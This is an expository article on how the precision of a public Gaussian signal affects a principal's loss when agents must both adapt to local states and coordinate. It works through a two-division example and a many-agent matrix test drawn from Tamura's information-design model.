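# The value of noisy information in organizations: estimation error and coordination distortion under Gaussian signals

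## The setting: a principal, agents who must adapt and coordinate, and a noisy signal

An organization often holds more information than the people who act for it. A headquarters collects sales records and market research from every region, while each regional manager sees only a small part of this information. Economists ask how much of it the headquarters should share and how accurate to make it. More accurate information never hurts one person facing one decision, but it can hurt when several people's decisions affect one another, because it also changes how closely their actions match, and they may care about that more or less than the organization does. Economists can work out exactly when accuracy helps if they make two simplifying assumptions, that losses grow with the square of a mistake and that signal errors follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution.

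### Adapting and coordinating

A drinks company has a headquarters and two regional divisions. Each division decides how sweet to make its version of the company's main drink. Tastes differ by region, and neither division knows its own region's taste in advance, but the headquarters can commission market research and share the results. The company saves money when the two recipes are similar, because it can buy ingredients for both at once.

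The headquarters is the *principal*, the party that decides what information to release. The divisions are the *agents*, and their sweetness levels are the actions a₁ and a₂. The *local state* xᵢ is the action that would suit agent i best if matching did not matter. Adaptation means bringing aᵢ close to xᵢ, and coordination means bringing a₁ and a₂ close to each other. When x₁ and x₂ differ, the agents cannot fully achieve both. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) gives the example of a multinational that gains economies of scale from similar product designs across regions but loses revenue where the designs fit local tastes less well.

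Models in this field use squared gaps to measure both kinds of failure. An agent loses (aᵢ − xᵢ)² from poor adaptation and β(a₁ − a₂)² from poor coordination. The *coordination weight* β is how much a mismatch between the two actions matters relative to a mismatch between an action and its local state. The principal has its own coordination weight, β̃, which may differ from β.

A squared loss penalizes large gaps disproportionately, so a gap of 2 produces four times the loss of a gap of 1. Any smooth loss that is lowest at a gap of zero is roughly quadratic near that point, which makes the squared form a reasonable approximation for modest gaps. It is a poor match when parts either fit together or don't. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, illustrate the coordination problem with such a case, camera design at Kodak, where groups working in parallel improved their own subsystems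 without telling the others and the parts then failed to fit together.

The main attraction of the square is what it does to uncertainty. If an agent believes that x has mean x̂ and variance v, the expected adaptation loss from action a is

E[(a − x)²] = (a − x̂)² + v.

The agent controls only (a − x̂)². An agent who doesn't want to match anyone therefore sets a = x̂ and bears the loss v, and no other feature of the agent's beliefs matters. An agent who also wants to match the other division chooses a weighted average of the expected local states, so this action also depends only on expectations.

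### What a noisy signal does to beliefs

Suppose that before any research x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The research produces a signal s = x + ε, where the noise ε is independent of x and normal with mean zero and variance κ². The signal's *precision* is 1/κ². After seeing s, the agent's expectation of x, the *posterior mean*, is

x̂ = μ + [σ²/(σ² + κ²)] · (s − μ).

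This is a case of a general rule for normal variables: the expected state changes in proportion to the signal's deviation from its mean, and the factor is the covariance of state and signal divided by the variance of the signal. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, uses this rule to solve for behavior in organizations.

If μ = 0, σ² = 1 and κ² = 1, the factor is 1/2 and the posterior mean is s/2. An agent who sees a signal of 3 expects a state of 1.5, because a signal that high is probably due partly to noise. A factor of 1/2 also minimizes the expected squared error. If the agent guesses bs, the error is (1 − b)x − bε, and its expected square is (1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. So the signal reduces the agent's uncertainty about the state from a variance of 1 to a variance of 1/2.

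The *estimation error* is the expected squared gap between the state and its posterior mean. The *revealed share*, R, is the fraction of the prior variance that the signal removes. It runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully known), and is 1/2 in the example. The formula is R = σ²/(σ² + κ²), which is also the fraction that multiplies the surprise in the signal. The estimation error is (1 − R)σ². The figures below are for a prior variance of 1.

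| Noise variance κ² | Precision 1/κ² | Posterior mean (μ = 0) | Remaining variance | Revealed share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | s/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | s/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2s/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3s/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | infinite | s | 0 | 1 |

Each further unit of precision removes less variance than the one before it. The first removes 1/2, the second 1/6, and the third 1/12. Under normality, the remaining variance is the same for every value of s, so a principal who chooses the precision in advance knows exactly how much estimation error will remain.

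### Where the variance goes

Split the state into the agent's expectation and the agent's error, x = x̂ + (x − x̂). The two parts have zero covariance. If they did not, the agent could use x̂ to predict the error and so improve the guess, and x̂ would not have been the best guess to begin with. The variances therefore add up:

Var(x) = Var(x̂) + E[(x − x̂)²].

Prior variance equals the variance of the posterior mean plus the estimation error. In the example, the signal s has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the posterior mean s/2 has variance 2/4 = 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 of the prior variance is estimation error. The identity holds for any signal about any state with finite variance, whether or not they are normally distributed, as long as agents update by Bayes' rule.

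Raising precision does not change the total variance on the left. It only moves variance from the estimation error to the posterior mean. Agents act on what they expect, so their actions vary more when their posterior means do. Without research, both drinks divisions choose the same average recipe every year, but with good research their recipes follow local tastes and in some years differ widely. The fall in estimation error always benefits the principal, but the extra variation in actions may not. The *coordination distortion* is the part of the principal's loss that comes from how agents act on what they know. It arises because their coordination incentives differ from the principal's aims.

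By the identity, the revealed share also equals Var(x̂)/Var(x). *Information Design for Adaptive Organizations* (Tamura, 2025) uses this ratio to measure how informative a signal is about each agent's local state. The same signal can have quite different revealed shares for different quantities. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and the headquarters announces only their exact average. The revealed share is 1 for the average and 0 for the difference x₁ − x₂. For each local state it is 1/2, because both posterior means equal the average, which has variance 1/2.

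### Why one decision-maker, or a team, always gains

If headquarters sets a single recipe for a single region, it chooses a = x̂, and its expected loss is the estimation error (1 − R)σ², which falls as precision rises. More generally, a person who receives better information can always ignore it, so having it cannot make that person worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, reach the same point for someone who supplies information to a single listener. Full disclosure is best for the supplier when the supplier's payoff is convex in the listener's beliefs. This condition holds when supplier and listener share a squared loss, because the supplier's expected payoff is then the average of x̂² minus a constant that no signal can alter, and x̂² is convex.

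The same can be true of a *team*, which economists define as a group whose members control different actions, and may know different things, but share one payoff. The idea dates from the 1950s. Radner and Marschak (1955) treated it in the working paper *Team Decision Problems*, a version of which was published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. A team that receives a more precise public signal could add noise that everyone observes and keep its old plan. Its best plan under the more precise signal must therefore do at least as well as its best plan under the noisier one.

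In some games, members who choose separately can miss the best plan. For example, two friends can keep meeting at the worse of two cafés because each expects the other there. Radner proved that this cannot happen when the shared payoff is concave, as a payoff built from squared losses is. Ui restates the theorem as follows: under mild technical conditions, any set of plans that satisfies every member's own condition for a best choice also maximizes the team's payoff.

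When the divisions share the headquarters' loss, research can reduce that loss even if it drives their actions apart. Suppose the two divisions already know that their local states average zero, and research then shows that the states are 1 and −1. The headquarters' loss is the sum of the two squared adaptation gaps and the squared gap between the actions. Without the research, both divisions choose 0, and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. With it, they choose 1/3 and −1/3. Each adaptation gap is then 2/3, as is the gap between the actions, so the loss is 4/9 + 4/9 + 4/9 = 4/3. The gap between the actions adds 4/9 to the loss, but better adaptation reduces it by 10/9.

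Now suppose the headquarters has the same loss function, but each division cares only about its own region. The divisions choose 1 and −1. Both adapt perfectly, but the gap between their actions is 2, so the headquarters loses 4. It would have lost only 2 if it had not shared the research. The facts and the signal are the same as in the previous case, and only the divisions' aims differ.

Differing goals make such harm possible but not certain. Ui likewise concludes that more information is always better under a common goal and can be worse under different ones. Hagenbach and Koessler (2011) similarly observe in *Full Disclosure in Decentralized Organizations* that communication becomes trivial when members agree on what to do in each state, apart from physical limits on who can talk to whom. Tamura therefore sees little need to restrict information where contracts or promotion rules align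 agents with the organization. But full alignment is a demanding condition. Even when two managers want to match each other and the organization wants them to match, they will coordinate too little, because neither counts the loss that a mismatch inflicts on the other.

### Commitment and the other assumptions

Besides squared losses and normally distributed states, Tamura's basic model assumes that the principal commits to a signal before anyone knows the states. It also assumes that the signal is public, that the agents have no private information, and that the local states are independent with the same mean and variance.

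Commitment means that the headquarters picks a procedure, such as the sample size of a survey or the level of detail in a monthly report, and then releases whatever that procedure yields. *LQG Information Design* (Ui, 2020) sets out the usual order of events: the designer chooses and announces the rule, nature draws the state and the signals, and the players act in equilibrium, each choosing a best response to the others. Because the agents know the rule, they discount a noisy report correctly and are not misled.

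Commitment to an imprecise rule can still be very valuable when aims differ. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, so a perfectly informative investigation leads to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

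A real headquarters might not keep such a promise once it had seen the numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the commitment assumption is strong, but they offer reasons to think it weaker than it looks. If the state is defined as the best information the principal could obtain, the principal only chooses how much to garble that information and doesn't need an unlimited ability to discover more. In their model, which has one listener, a sender who has used the optimal signal never wants to generate more information afterwards. They also note that organizations often bind themselves through contracts or reputation. Firms commit to the information they will seek for performance reviews, and university departments follow fixed rules about what they collect for tenure decisions. Where commitment fails, the payoff under commitment is still an upper limit on what the sender could gain by communicating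 in any other way.

A *public signal* is a message that every agent sees and knows the others see. Both divisions then hold the same expectations about x₁ and x₂, and each can work out what the other will do. If agents also had private signals, each would have to guess what the others had learned. Assuming no private information is reasonable for facts that the center produces, such as pooled sales data or a commissioned survey, but less so for what a manager learns by talking to customers. Alonso and colleagues instead assume that each division manager observes local conditions and headquarters observes none. The states are also assumed to be independent, so learning x₁ gives no information about x₂. Regional tastes often move together, and Tamura treats correlated states as an extension.

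### Where the model comes from

The model joins two lines of research. One, on adaptation and coordination, is mostly about how to arrange jobs and authority. Dessein and Santos model a team whose employees observe local information and pass it on imperfectly, and they ask how many tasks each employee should have and how freely each should respond to local conditions. They find that organizations tend to be either rigid and specialized, with little communication, or flexible, with broad jobs and a lot of communication. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, the information belongs to division managers who favor their own division's profits and can exaggerate without penalty. They show that leaving decisions with those managers can outperform central control even when coordination is very important, because a strong need to match their decisions makes the managers more willing to listen to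 each other. Rantakari (2008), in *Governing Adaptation*, also compares ways of allocating decision rights, and finds that the performance gap between centralized and decentralized decisions does not consistently widen or narrow as coordination becomes more important.

The other line is Bayesian persuasion, the study of how a party who controls information, but not actions, should design what others learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the standard model, which has one sender and one receiver. Tamura applies their approach to an organization with many agents. The agents choose their own actions, and the principal takes their incentives as given and can adjust only the public signal.

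## Two agents: how precision changes the principal's loss

Tamura's 2025 paper gives two examples that differ only in who wants the two agents to match each other. In one, only the agents do, and in the other, only the principal does. In both, more precision lowers the estimation error and raises the coordination distortion. When only the agents want to match, the estimation error always falls by more than the distortion rises. When only the principal wants them to match, which change is larger depends on how much a mismatch adds to the principal's loss.

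### The losses and the signal

As before, the local states x₁ and x₂ of the drinks company's two divisions are independent with variance σ², and division i's loss is

(aᵢ − xᵢ)² + β(a₁ − a₂)²,

while the headquarters' loss is

(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + 2β̃(a₁ − a₂)².

The 2 appears because Tamura's principal counts the mismatch once for each agent. If β̃ equals β, the headquarters' loss is the sum of the divisions' losses. Tamura's basic model has a single weight for everyone, and switches that determine whether the agents, the principal, both or neither care about matching. Turning a switch off is equivalent to setting that party's weight to zero, so the two examples are the cases β̃ = 0 and β = 0.

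In both examples, the headquarters tells the divisions the exact average of the two local states, x̄ = (x₁ + x₂)/2. If the average rises by one unit, both divisions make their recipes one unit sweeter, whatever β is. Both recipes then fit local tastes better and the gap between them stays the same, so this part of the message is always worth sending. It cuts the headquarters' expected loss from 2σ² to σ².

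The divisions still don't know the difference between the two regions' states, d = x₁ − x₂, because the average of two independent states with equal variances provides no information about it.

The headquarters also releases a noisy measurement of the first region's taste, s = x₁ + ε, where the noise ε has variance κ². A division that knows the average can write x₁ as x̄ + d/2 and x₂ as x̄ − d/2. It can therefore turn the measurement into news about the difference:

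s − x̄ = d/2 + ε.

Half the difference has variance σ²/2, so the revealed share of the difference is

R = (σ²/2)/(σ²/2 + κ²) = σ²/(σ² + 2κ²).

Raising the precision 1/κ² raises R from 0, where the divisions know only the average, toward 1, where they know both states exactly. They expect the difference between the states to be d̂ = 2R(s − x̄).

Suppose σ² = 1 and κ² = 1/2, so that R = 1/2, and suppose the average is 10 and the measurement of the first region is 11. If the measurement were exact, the first region would be at 11 and the second at 9, a difference of 2. The divisions halve this difference to 1, so their posterior means are x̂₁ = 10.5 and x̂₂ = 9.5. Measuring one region moves both expectations in opposite directions because the average is fixed.

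The difference has variance 2σ². Of this, 2σ²R is the variance of d̂ and 2σ²(1 − R) is the variance of the remaining error, d − d̂. An error about the difference produces an error half as large about each local state, so the two estimation errors add up to

2 × (1/4) × 2σ²(1 − R) = σ²(1 − R).

This term is the same whatever the divisions and the headquarters want.

### When only the agents want to match

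Suppose that β is positive and β̃ is zero. Each division's manager may be judged partly on whether the company's drinks taste alike, for example, although the company itself gains nothing from similar recipes. Division 1's best choice satisfies

(a₁ − x̂₁) + β(a₁ − a₂) = 0,

and the condition for division 2 is its mirror image. Adding the two conditions shows that the actions have the same sum as the expectations, a₁ + a₂ = x̂₁ + x̂₂. Subtracting them gives (1 + 2β)(a₁ − a₂) = x̂₁ − x̂₂. Together these yield the equilibrium action

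a₁ = [(1 + β)/(1 + 2β)] x̂₁ + [β/(1 + 2β)] x̂₂,

and a₂ is the same with the two expectations exchanged. At β = 0 each division follows its own expected local state. As β grows, the two weights approach one half and both divisions move toward the average. With β = 1 the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so divisions that expect 10.5 and 9.5 choose about 10.17 and 9.83. The headquarters, which doesn't mind the gap, would have preferred 10.5 and 9.5.

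A recipe can miss local taste for two reasons. The division may hold back from what it expects, and what it expects may be wrong:

aᵢ − xᵢ = (aᵢ − x̂ᵢ) + (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ).

The estimation error is uncorrelated with anything the division knows, so the expected squares of the two parts add up. The estimation errors contribute σ²(1 − R). As for holding back, the equilibrium formula puts each action β/(1 + 2β) times the expected difference away from the division's own expectation. The expected squares for the two divisions sum to

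2 × [β/(1 + 2β)]² × 2σ²R = σ²[2β/(1 + 2β)]²R.

The headquarters' expected loss is then

σ²{[2β/(1 + 2β)]²R + (1 − R)}.

The term in R is the coordination distortion, and the term in 1 − R is the estimation error. More precision raises the distortion, because divisions that expect larger differences hold back by larger amounts. But 2β/(1 + 2β) is less than 1 for every β, so the distortion always rises by less than the estimation error falls. With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the loss is 1 when the divisions know only the average, 0.72 when R is one half (0.22 from distortion and 0.50 from estimation error), and 0.44 when they know everything, all of it from distortion.

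A stronger wish to match makes information less valuable to headquarters, but never harmful. At β = 10, full knowledge lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.91. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the loss stays at 1 however good the research is, because both divisions make the average recipe whatever they learn about the difference.

### When only the principal wants matching

When β is zero and β̃ is positive, the saving on ingredients goes to the headquarters' budget, and the divisions ignore it. Each division sets its action equal to its estimate, aᵢ = x̂ᵢ, so the headquarters' loss from poor adaptation is only the estimation error, σ²(1 − R).

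The gap between the recipes is the expected difference, d̂, whose expected square is 2σ²R. The headquarters multiplies this by 2β̃, which makes its total loss

σ²[(1 − R) + 4β̃R].

One intermediate line in Tamura's derivation has a factor of 4β where his definitions give 2β. His final expression is correct and agrees with the one here.

Raising R by 0.1 reduces estimation error by 0.1σ² and increases the loss from mismatched recipes by 0.4β̃σ². These changes cancel out at β̃ = 1/4. If β̃ is lower, the headquarters should make the signal as precise as it can, and if β̃ is higher, it should reveal nothing about the difference. The table gives the expected loss for σ² = 1.

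| Who wants to match | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agents, β = 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Only the principal, β̃ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Only the principal, β̃ = 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the principal, β̃ = 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 4 |

A threshold of one quarter may look low, since it means that information can do harm even when a mismatch seems to matter much less than poor adaptation. Two effects explain it, and each contributes a factor of two to the 4 in 4β̃. First, the headquarters counts each mismatch twice. Second, when the two divisions move away from their average by equal amounts in opposite directions, the squared gap between them is twice the sum of their squared moves. For example, if one moves half a unit up and the other half a unit down, the squares of their moves sum to 1/2, but the gap is a full unit and its square is 1.

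With β̃ = 1, perfect information about both regions quadruples the loss. Telling the divisions nothing, not even the average, would be better, since the loss would then be 2.

### One formula for any pair of weights

In most organizations both sides care about coordination to some degree. When β and β̃ are both positive, the divisions behave as they did when only they wanted to match, because their own incentives are the same. The gap between their actions is d̂/(1 + 2β). The headquarters bears the estimation error, the cost of holding back and the cost of the remaining mismatch:

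σ²{(1 − R) + [4β²/(1 + 2β)²]R + [4β̃/(1 + 2β)²]R}.

Collecting the terms in R gives

loss = σ²(1 − ωR), where ω = (1 + 4β − 4β̃)/(1 + 2β)².

Tamura derives ω in an extension of his model that lets the two weights differ. (With more than two agents, several such numbers replace the single ω, and they are the eigenvalues of a matrix he calls V.) The denominator is always positive, so precision lowers the principal's loss exactly when

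β̃ < β + 1/4.

Setting β̃ = 0 or β = 0 in the formula gives the two examples. The formula also shows that a principal with β̃ below 1/4 should always inform the agents fully, even if the agents have no wish to match each other.

The same boundary appears in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure* (Tamura, 2012), where states are uniformly distributed, so the boundary doesn't depend on normality. In that paper, two agents sell a principal's products and choose which customers to target. Tamura compared full disclosure, disclosure of the average alone, and no disclosure. In the notation used here, full disclosure beats disclosing the average when β̃ is below β + 1/4 and does worse above that point. Once β̃ exceeds 1/2 + 2β + β², full disclosure is worse than no disclosure. He also proved that no other rule, even a random one, can improve on the better of full disclosure and disclosing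 the average.

The next table fixes the principal's weight at β̃ = 1 and varies the agents' weight, again with σ² = 1. The loss when only the average is known is 1 in every row.

| Agents' weight β | ω | Loss under full revelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Full revelation works best at β = 2, twice the principal's weight on mismatch, because the doubled weight makes up for each agent ignoring the other's loss from mismatch. Agents with β = 1 have the same weight as the principal but still coordinate too little. The principal still gains by informing them, as it does for any β above 0.75, so too little coordination is not a sufficient reason to withhold information.

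The model of Alonso and colleagues illustrates how far incentives must diverge before more precise information does harm. Each division manager puts a weight between one half and one on his own division's profit and the rest on the other division's. Each division's profit includes its own cost of mismatch. If both managers know the same facts, they behave like agents whose β lies between β̃, for a manager who cares only about his own division, and 2β̃, for one who cares equally about both. Throughout this range β̃ is below β + 1/4, so a more precise public signal always helps. Information can become harmful in this setting only if managers who favor their own division also escape part of its mismatch cost, as they do in the drinks company when the savings on ingredients go to the headquarters.

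Full revelation is thus the best policy over a wide range of weights. In some other models of organizations it rarely is. In *On Transparency in Organizations*, Jehiel (2015) considers a principal who knows more than the agent whose behavior it wants to influence. He shows that the principal can generically (in all but exceptional cases) do better than full transparency whenever a fully informed agent would choose the same action in several different states. This happens in particular when the principal's information has more dimensions than the agent's action. The two drinks divisions don't meet this condition, because they take two actions in response to two local states, and for any finite β a change in the states changes at least one action.

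### Why noise can correct too little coordination but not too much

Let t be the gap between the agents' actions as a share of the difference they expect. In equilibrium t = 1/(1 + 2β), which equals 1 when the agents care only about adaptation and falls toward zero as they care more about matching.

When the signal removes some of the uncertainty about the difference, the estimation error falls, but the agents now act on what they have learned. For each unit of R the estimation error falls by σ², and the cost of how the agents act rises by

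σ²[(1 − t)² + 4β̃t²].

The part (1 − t)² is the cost of holding back, and 4β̃t² is the cost of mismatch. If the agents don't respond at all, t is 0 and the expression equals σ², so the news has no effect on the total loss. As t rises from 0, the cost falls until it reaches its minimum at

t* = 1/(1 + 4β̃),

which is the response the principal would choose. Beyond t* the cost rises again. The expression is a parabola, symmetric around its lowest point, so it returns to σ² at exactly 2t*. More precise information therefore helps whenever the agents respond to it less than twice as strongly as the principal would like.

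Agents who coordinate too much respond less than t*, but the principal is still better off than if they did not respond at all. Agents who coordinate too little respond more than t*, and the principal would prefer that they had never heard the news only if their response exceeds 2t*. With β̃ = 1, the ideal response is 0.2 and the limit is 0.4, which agents reach at β = 0.75. Agents with no wish to coordinate respond with t = 1, five times the ideal.

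A principal can coordinate agents who have no reason to coordinate by withholding information from them. If the managers of two divisions know only the average of the local states, both choose that average, so their recipes match perfectly even if neither manager cares about matching. Tamura describes this as correlating the agents' expectations in order to correlate their actions. Withholding information about how the local states differ keeps actions together but cannot push them apart, so it doesn't help a principal whose agents already stay too close to each other.

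This method worsens adaptation. In the two-agent model, each posterior mean has variance σ²(1 + R)/2, and the covariance between them is σ²(1 − R)/2. The variance and covariance always add up to σ², so if the headquarters lowers R to make the divisions' expectations move together more, each division learns less about its own region by the same amount. Tamura's 2012 paper proves that this trade-off applies to every disclosure rule that treats two independent, equally variable states alike, so none of these rules could give the divisions expectations that were as informative but more closely correlated.

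When agents overreact, a moderately noisy signal can be worse than knowing only the average, even though noise makes them cautious. Take β = 0 and β̃ = 1 again, where the headquarters would like the gap between the recipes to be one fifth of the true difference. A signal with R = 0.2 produces this gap on average, because the divisions discount the signal by four fifths. But the expected loss is 1.6, compared with 1 if they know only the average. The divisions cannot separate the true difference from the noise, so they respond to both. Their response to the true difference accounts for 0.8 of the loss, which is the lowest possible loss. Their response to the noise adds another 0.8, because it moves the recipes apart without bringing them closer to local tastes.

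This is also why the loss is linear in R, so intermediate precision is never strictly better than both extremes unless precision itself costs something.

In the example where only the headquarters wants matching, a headquarters that prefers in advance to announce only the average still prefers to do so after seeing the research. If it withholds a true difference of d, both divisions stay at the average and its loss is d²/2. If it reveals the difference, its loss is 2β̃d². Revealing is therefore worse when β̃ exceeds 1/4, for any nonzero d.

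Lying is a greater temptation for the headquarters. With β̃ = 1 and a true difference of 2, it would like the divisions to believe the difference is 0.4, because they would then choose the recipes it prefers. Divisions that suspected this would stop taking its figures at face value. Tamura argued in 2012 that a principal can credibly commit when others can later check its information, as with survey data or experts' reports, because a false statement would damage its reputation or expose it to legal action. He added that simple rules are easier to check than complex ones. A published average is easy to check, since anyone who later sees the regional figures can recompute it.

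### Separating the effect of incentives from the effect of knowledge

The loss of 4 under full revelation suggests that the headquarters might be better off if no one knew the regional tastes. We can tell whether the knowledge itself or the divisions' use of it causes the loss by comparing their behavior with the best use of the same information.

Alonso and colleagues work out what a headquarters would do if it made both decisions itself. It would set each action to a weighted average of the two expected local states, with a weight of

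(1 + 2β̃)/(1 + 4β̃)

on the division's own state and the remainder on the other's. The weight on the division's own state falls from 1, when coordination doesn't matter, toward 1/2 as coordination becomes all-important. The resulting gap between the actions is d̂/(1 + 4β̃), which is the ideal response t*. With β̃ = 1 and expectations of 10.5 and 9.5, the headquarters would choose recipes of 10.1 and 9.9.

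If the divisions followed this plan, the expected loss would be

σ²[1 − R/(1 + 4β̃)].

It falls as R rises, for every value of β̃, as it would for a team. When the divisions care only about adaptation, the headquarters' loss exceeds this ideal by

16β̃²Rσ²/(1 + 4β̃).

The table splits the loss in this way for σ² = 1.

| | Ideal use of the information | Excess from the divisions' incentives | Total loss |
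|---|---|---|---|
| β̃ = 0.1, R = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| β̃ = 0.1, R = 1 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| β̃ = 1, R = 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| β̃ = 1, R = 1 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4 |

At β̃ = 1 and R = 1, full knowledge would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.80 if the divisions used it as the headquarters wished. Under their actual incentives the loss is 4, so incentives account for the other 3.2. Tamura's coordination term, 4β̃R, therefore includes some loss that no change of incentives could remove, because when regional tastes differ, even the best pair of recipes is neither fully adapted to those tastes nor fully matched.

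The excess grows with R even at β̃ = 0.1, where more precision lowers the total loss. A company can therefore gain from sharing better research even as its managers' decisions move further from the ones it would have chosen.

Since the excess is proportional to R, better incentives reduce the loss most when the divisions are well informed. With β̃ = 1, correcting the divisions' incentives lowers the headquarters' loss by 3.2 if they know both local states and by nothing if they know only the average. Full information lowers the loss by 0.2 when incentives are right and raises it by 3 when the divisions care only about adaptation. If a company plans both to share more data and to reward managers for the results of the whole firm, sharing the data first could therefore increase its loss until the new rewards take effect.

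Some companies have good reasons not to correct the incentives. Alonso and colleagues point out that a manager's skill and effort show up mainly in the results of his own division, so pay, promotion and reputation tend to depend on those results. Tying rewards equally to every division's performance would weaken managers' motivation to work hard on their own divisions. If the resulting gap between β and β̃ is large enough, the best public signal headquarters can send reveals nothing about regional differences.

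Some organizations get much the same result by restricting what employees may do with information. In Dessein and Santos's model, an organization can have employees follow a plan agreed in advance and ignore local news, which coordinates their work without communication. They mention the assembly line, where tasks must fit together exactly and the firm tightly scripts each worker's movements. The plan makes up for unreliable communication among employees who share a goal. Tamura's principal cannot control the agents' actions in this way, so it can keep those actions together only by not telling the agents how their circumstances differ.

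## Many agents: a general test for whether precision helps

With two divisions, the headquarters has one difference to reveal or withhold, and the sign of one number, ω, determines whether precision helps. A company with ten divisions has nine independent differences, and information about some may help while information about others does harm. Tamura's 2025 model therefore replaces ω with a matrix, V, for testing any signal the headquarters might send.

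### The principal's payoff with n agents

The *incentive graph* links each pair of agents who want to match each other, and the *synergy graph* links each pair whose matching benefits the principal. Agent i loses (aᵢ − xᵢ)² from poor adaptation, plus β(aᵢ − aⱼ)² for each agent j linked to it in the incentive graph. The principal loses the sum of the n adaptation losses, plus 2β̃(aᵢ − aⱼ)² for each pair linked in the synergy graph.

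A *Laplacian matrix* represents such a network. Each diagonal entry is the number of links an agent has, and each other entry is −1 if the two agents are linked and 0 if they are not. L denotes the Laplacian of the incentive graph, L̃ that of the synergy graph, and I the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any list of actions a, the product a'La is the sum of the squared differences between the actions of each pair linked in the incentive graph, and a'L̃a is the same sum for the synergy graph.

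Agent i's best choice satisfies

(aᵢ − x̂ᵢ) + β Σⱼ (aᵢ − aⱼ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the agents linked to i. Stacking the n conditions gives (I + βL)a = x̂, so the equilibrium actions are a = Bx̂ with B = (I + βL)⁻¹.

The principal's expected payoff, which is minus its expected loss, is

−E[(a − x)'(a − x)] − 2β̃E[a'L̃a].

The first term expands to −E[a'a] + 2E[a'x] − E[x'x]. Estimation errors are uncorrelated with everything the agents know, so E[a'x] equals E[a'x̂], and the equilibrium condition lets us replace x̂ with (I + βL)a. Collecting terms gives the formula that Tamura uses:

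payoff = −E[x'x] + E[x̂'Vx̂], where V = B(I + 2βL − 2β̃L̃)B.

If we measure the states from their common mean, the first term, −nσ², is the payoff when nobody learns anything. The second term is the gain from information, and it is the only term the principal can influence.

The two outer B's in V convert expectations into actions, and the three terms between them give the value of those actions to the principal. The term I is the gain from actions that follow the states. The term 2βL adds a further gain when agents who want to match act differently. Their actions differ only when their expected states differ by much more, so each unit of difference in their actions improves the fit to the states by more. The term −2β̃L̃ subtracts the loss from the mismatches the principal cares about.

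The gain equals the sum of each Vᵢᵢ times the variance of x̂ᵢ, plus twice the sum over pairs of Vᵢⱼ times the covariance of x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ. The diagonal entries of V therefore give the value of informing agents about one state, and the off-diagonal entries give the value of making two expectations move together. For two divisions with β = 0 and β̃ = 1, the rows of V are (−1, 2) and (2, −1), so variance in either expectation is harmful and covariance is valuable. Announcing the average produces variances of σ²/2 and a covariance of σ²/2, for a gain of −σ²/2 − σ²/2 + 2σ² = σ². Announcing both states produces variances of σ² and no covariance, for a gain of −2σ².

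### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix usually changes their proportions. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1) turns (1, 0) into (−1, 2). But it leaves (1, 1) unchanged and multiplies (1, −1) by −3, giving (−3, 3). An *eigenvector* is a list that the matrix only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −3.

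The symmetric matrix V has n rows, so it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any set of expectations is therefore a sum of n components, one along each eigenvector. To get x̂'Vx̂, multiply the squared length of each component by its eigenvalue and add the results. This sum has no cross terms, so the principal can judge each component separately. In the example, news that raises both expectations by one unit adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the payoff, and news that raises one and lowers the other by one unit adds −3 × 2 = −6. The second eigenvalue, −3, is the ω of the two-agent formula.

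If no eigenvalue is negative, x̂'Vx̂ cannot be negative for any expectations, and V is *positive semidefinite*.

### The test for one noisy signal

Suppose the headquarters releases

s = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + ε = c'x + ε,

where the noise ε has variance κ². The weights c determine what the signal is about. Equal weights give a measurement of the average, (1, 0, …, 0) gives a measurement of the first region, and (1, −1, 0, …, 0) gives a measurement of the difference between the first two.

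If the states are independent with variance σ², the covariance of xᵢ with the signal is σ²cᵢ, and the signal's variance is σ²c'c + κ². The expectations are therefore

x̂ = [σ²/(σ²c'c + κ²)] · s · c.

They are always a multiple of c, however noisy the signal. Substituting them into E[x̂'Vx̂] gives

gain = σ²R · (c'Vc)/(c'c), where R = σ²c'c/(σ²c'c + κ²)

is the revealed share of c'x. Everything on the right except c'Vc is positive, so the gain has the sign of c'Vc at every precision. When c'Vc is positive, each increase in precision helps. When it is negative, each increase does further harm. Changing the precision changes the size of the signal's effect but never its direction.

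The ratio c'Vc/c'c is a weighted average of V's eigenvalues, with more weight on those whose eigenvectors are most closely aligned with c. The most valuable single signal therefore uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as its weights.

Suppose only the principal wants matching. Then β = 0, B = I and V = I − 2β̃L̃. For a signal about x₁ alone, c'Vc is the entry V₁₁, which for two divisions is 1 − 2β̃. The signal helps if β̃ is below 1/2. Only division 1 reacts to it, which reduces adaptation losses by σ²R but raises mismatch losses by 2β̃σ²R.

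### Why the answer depends on what is already public

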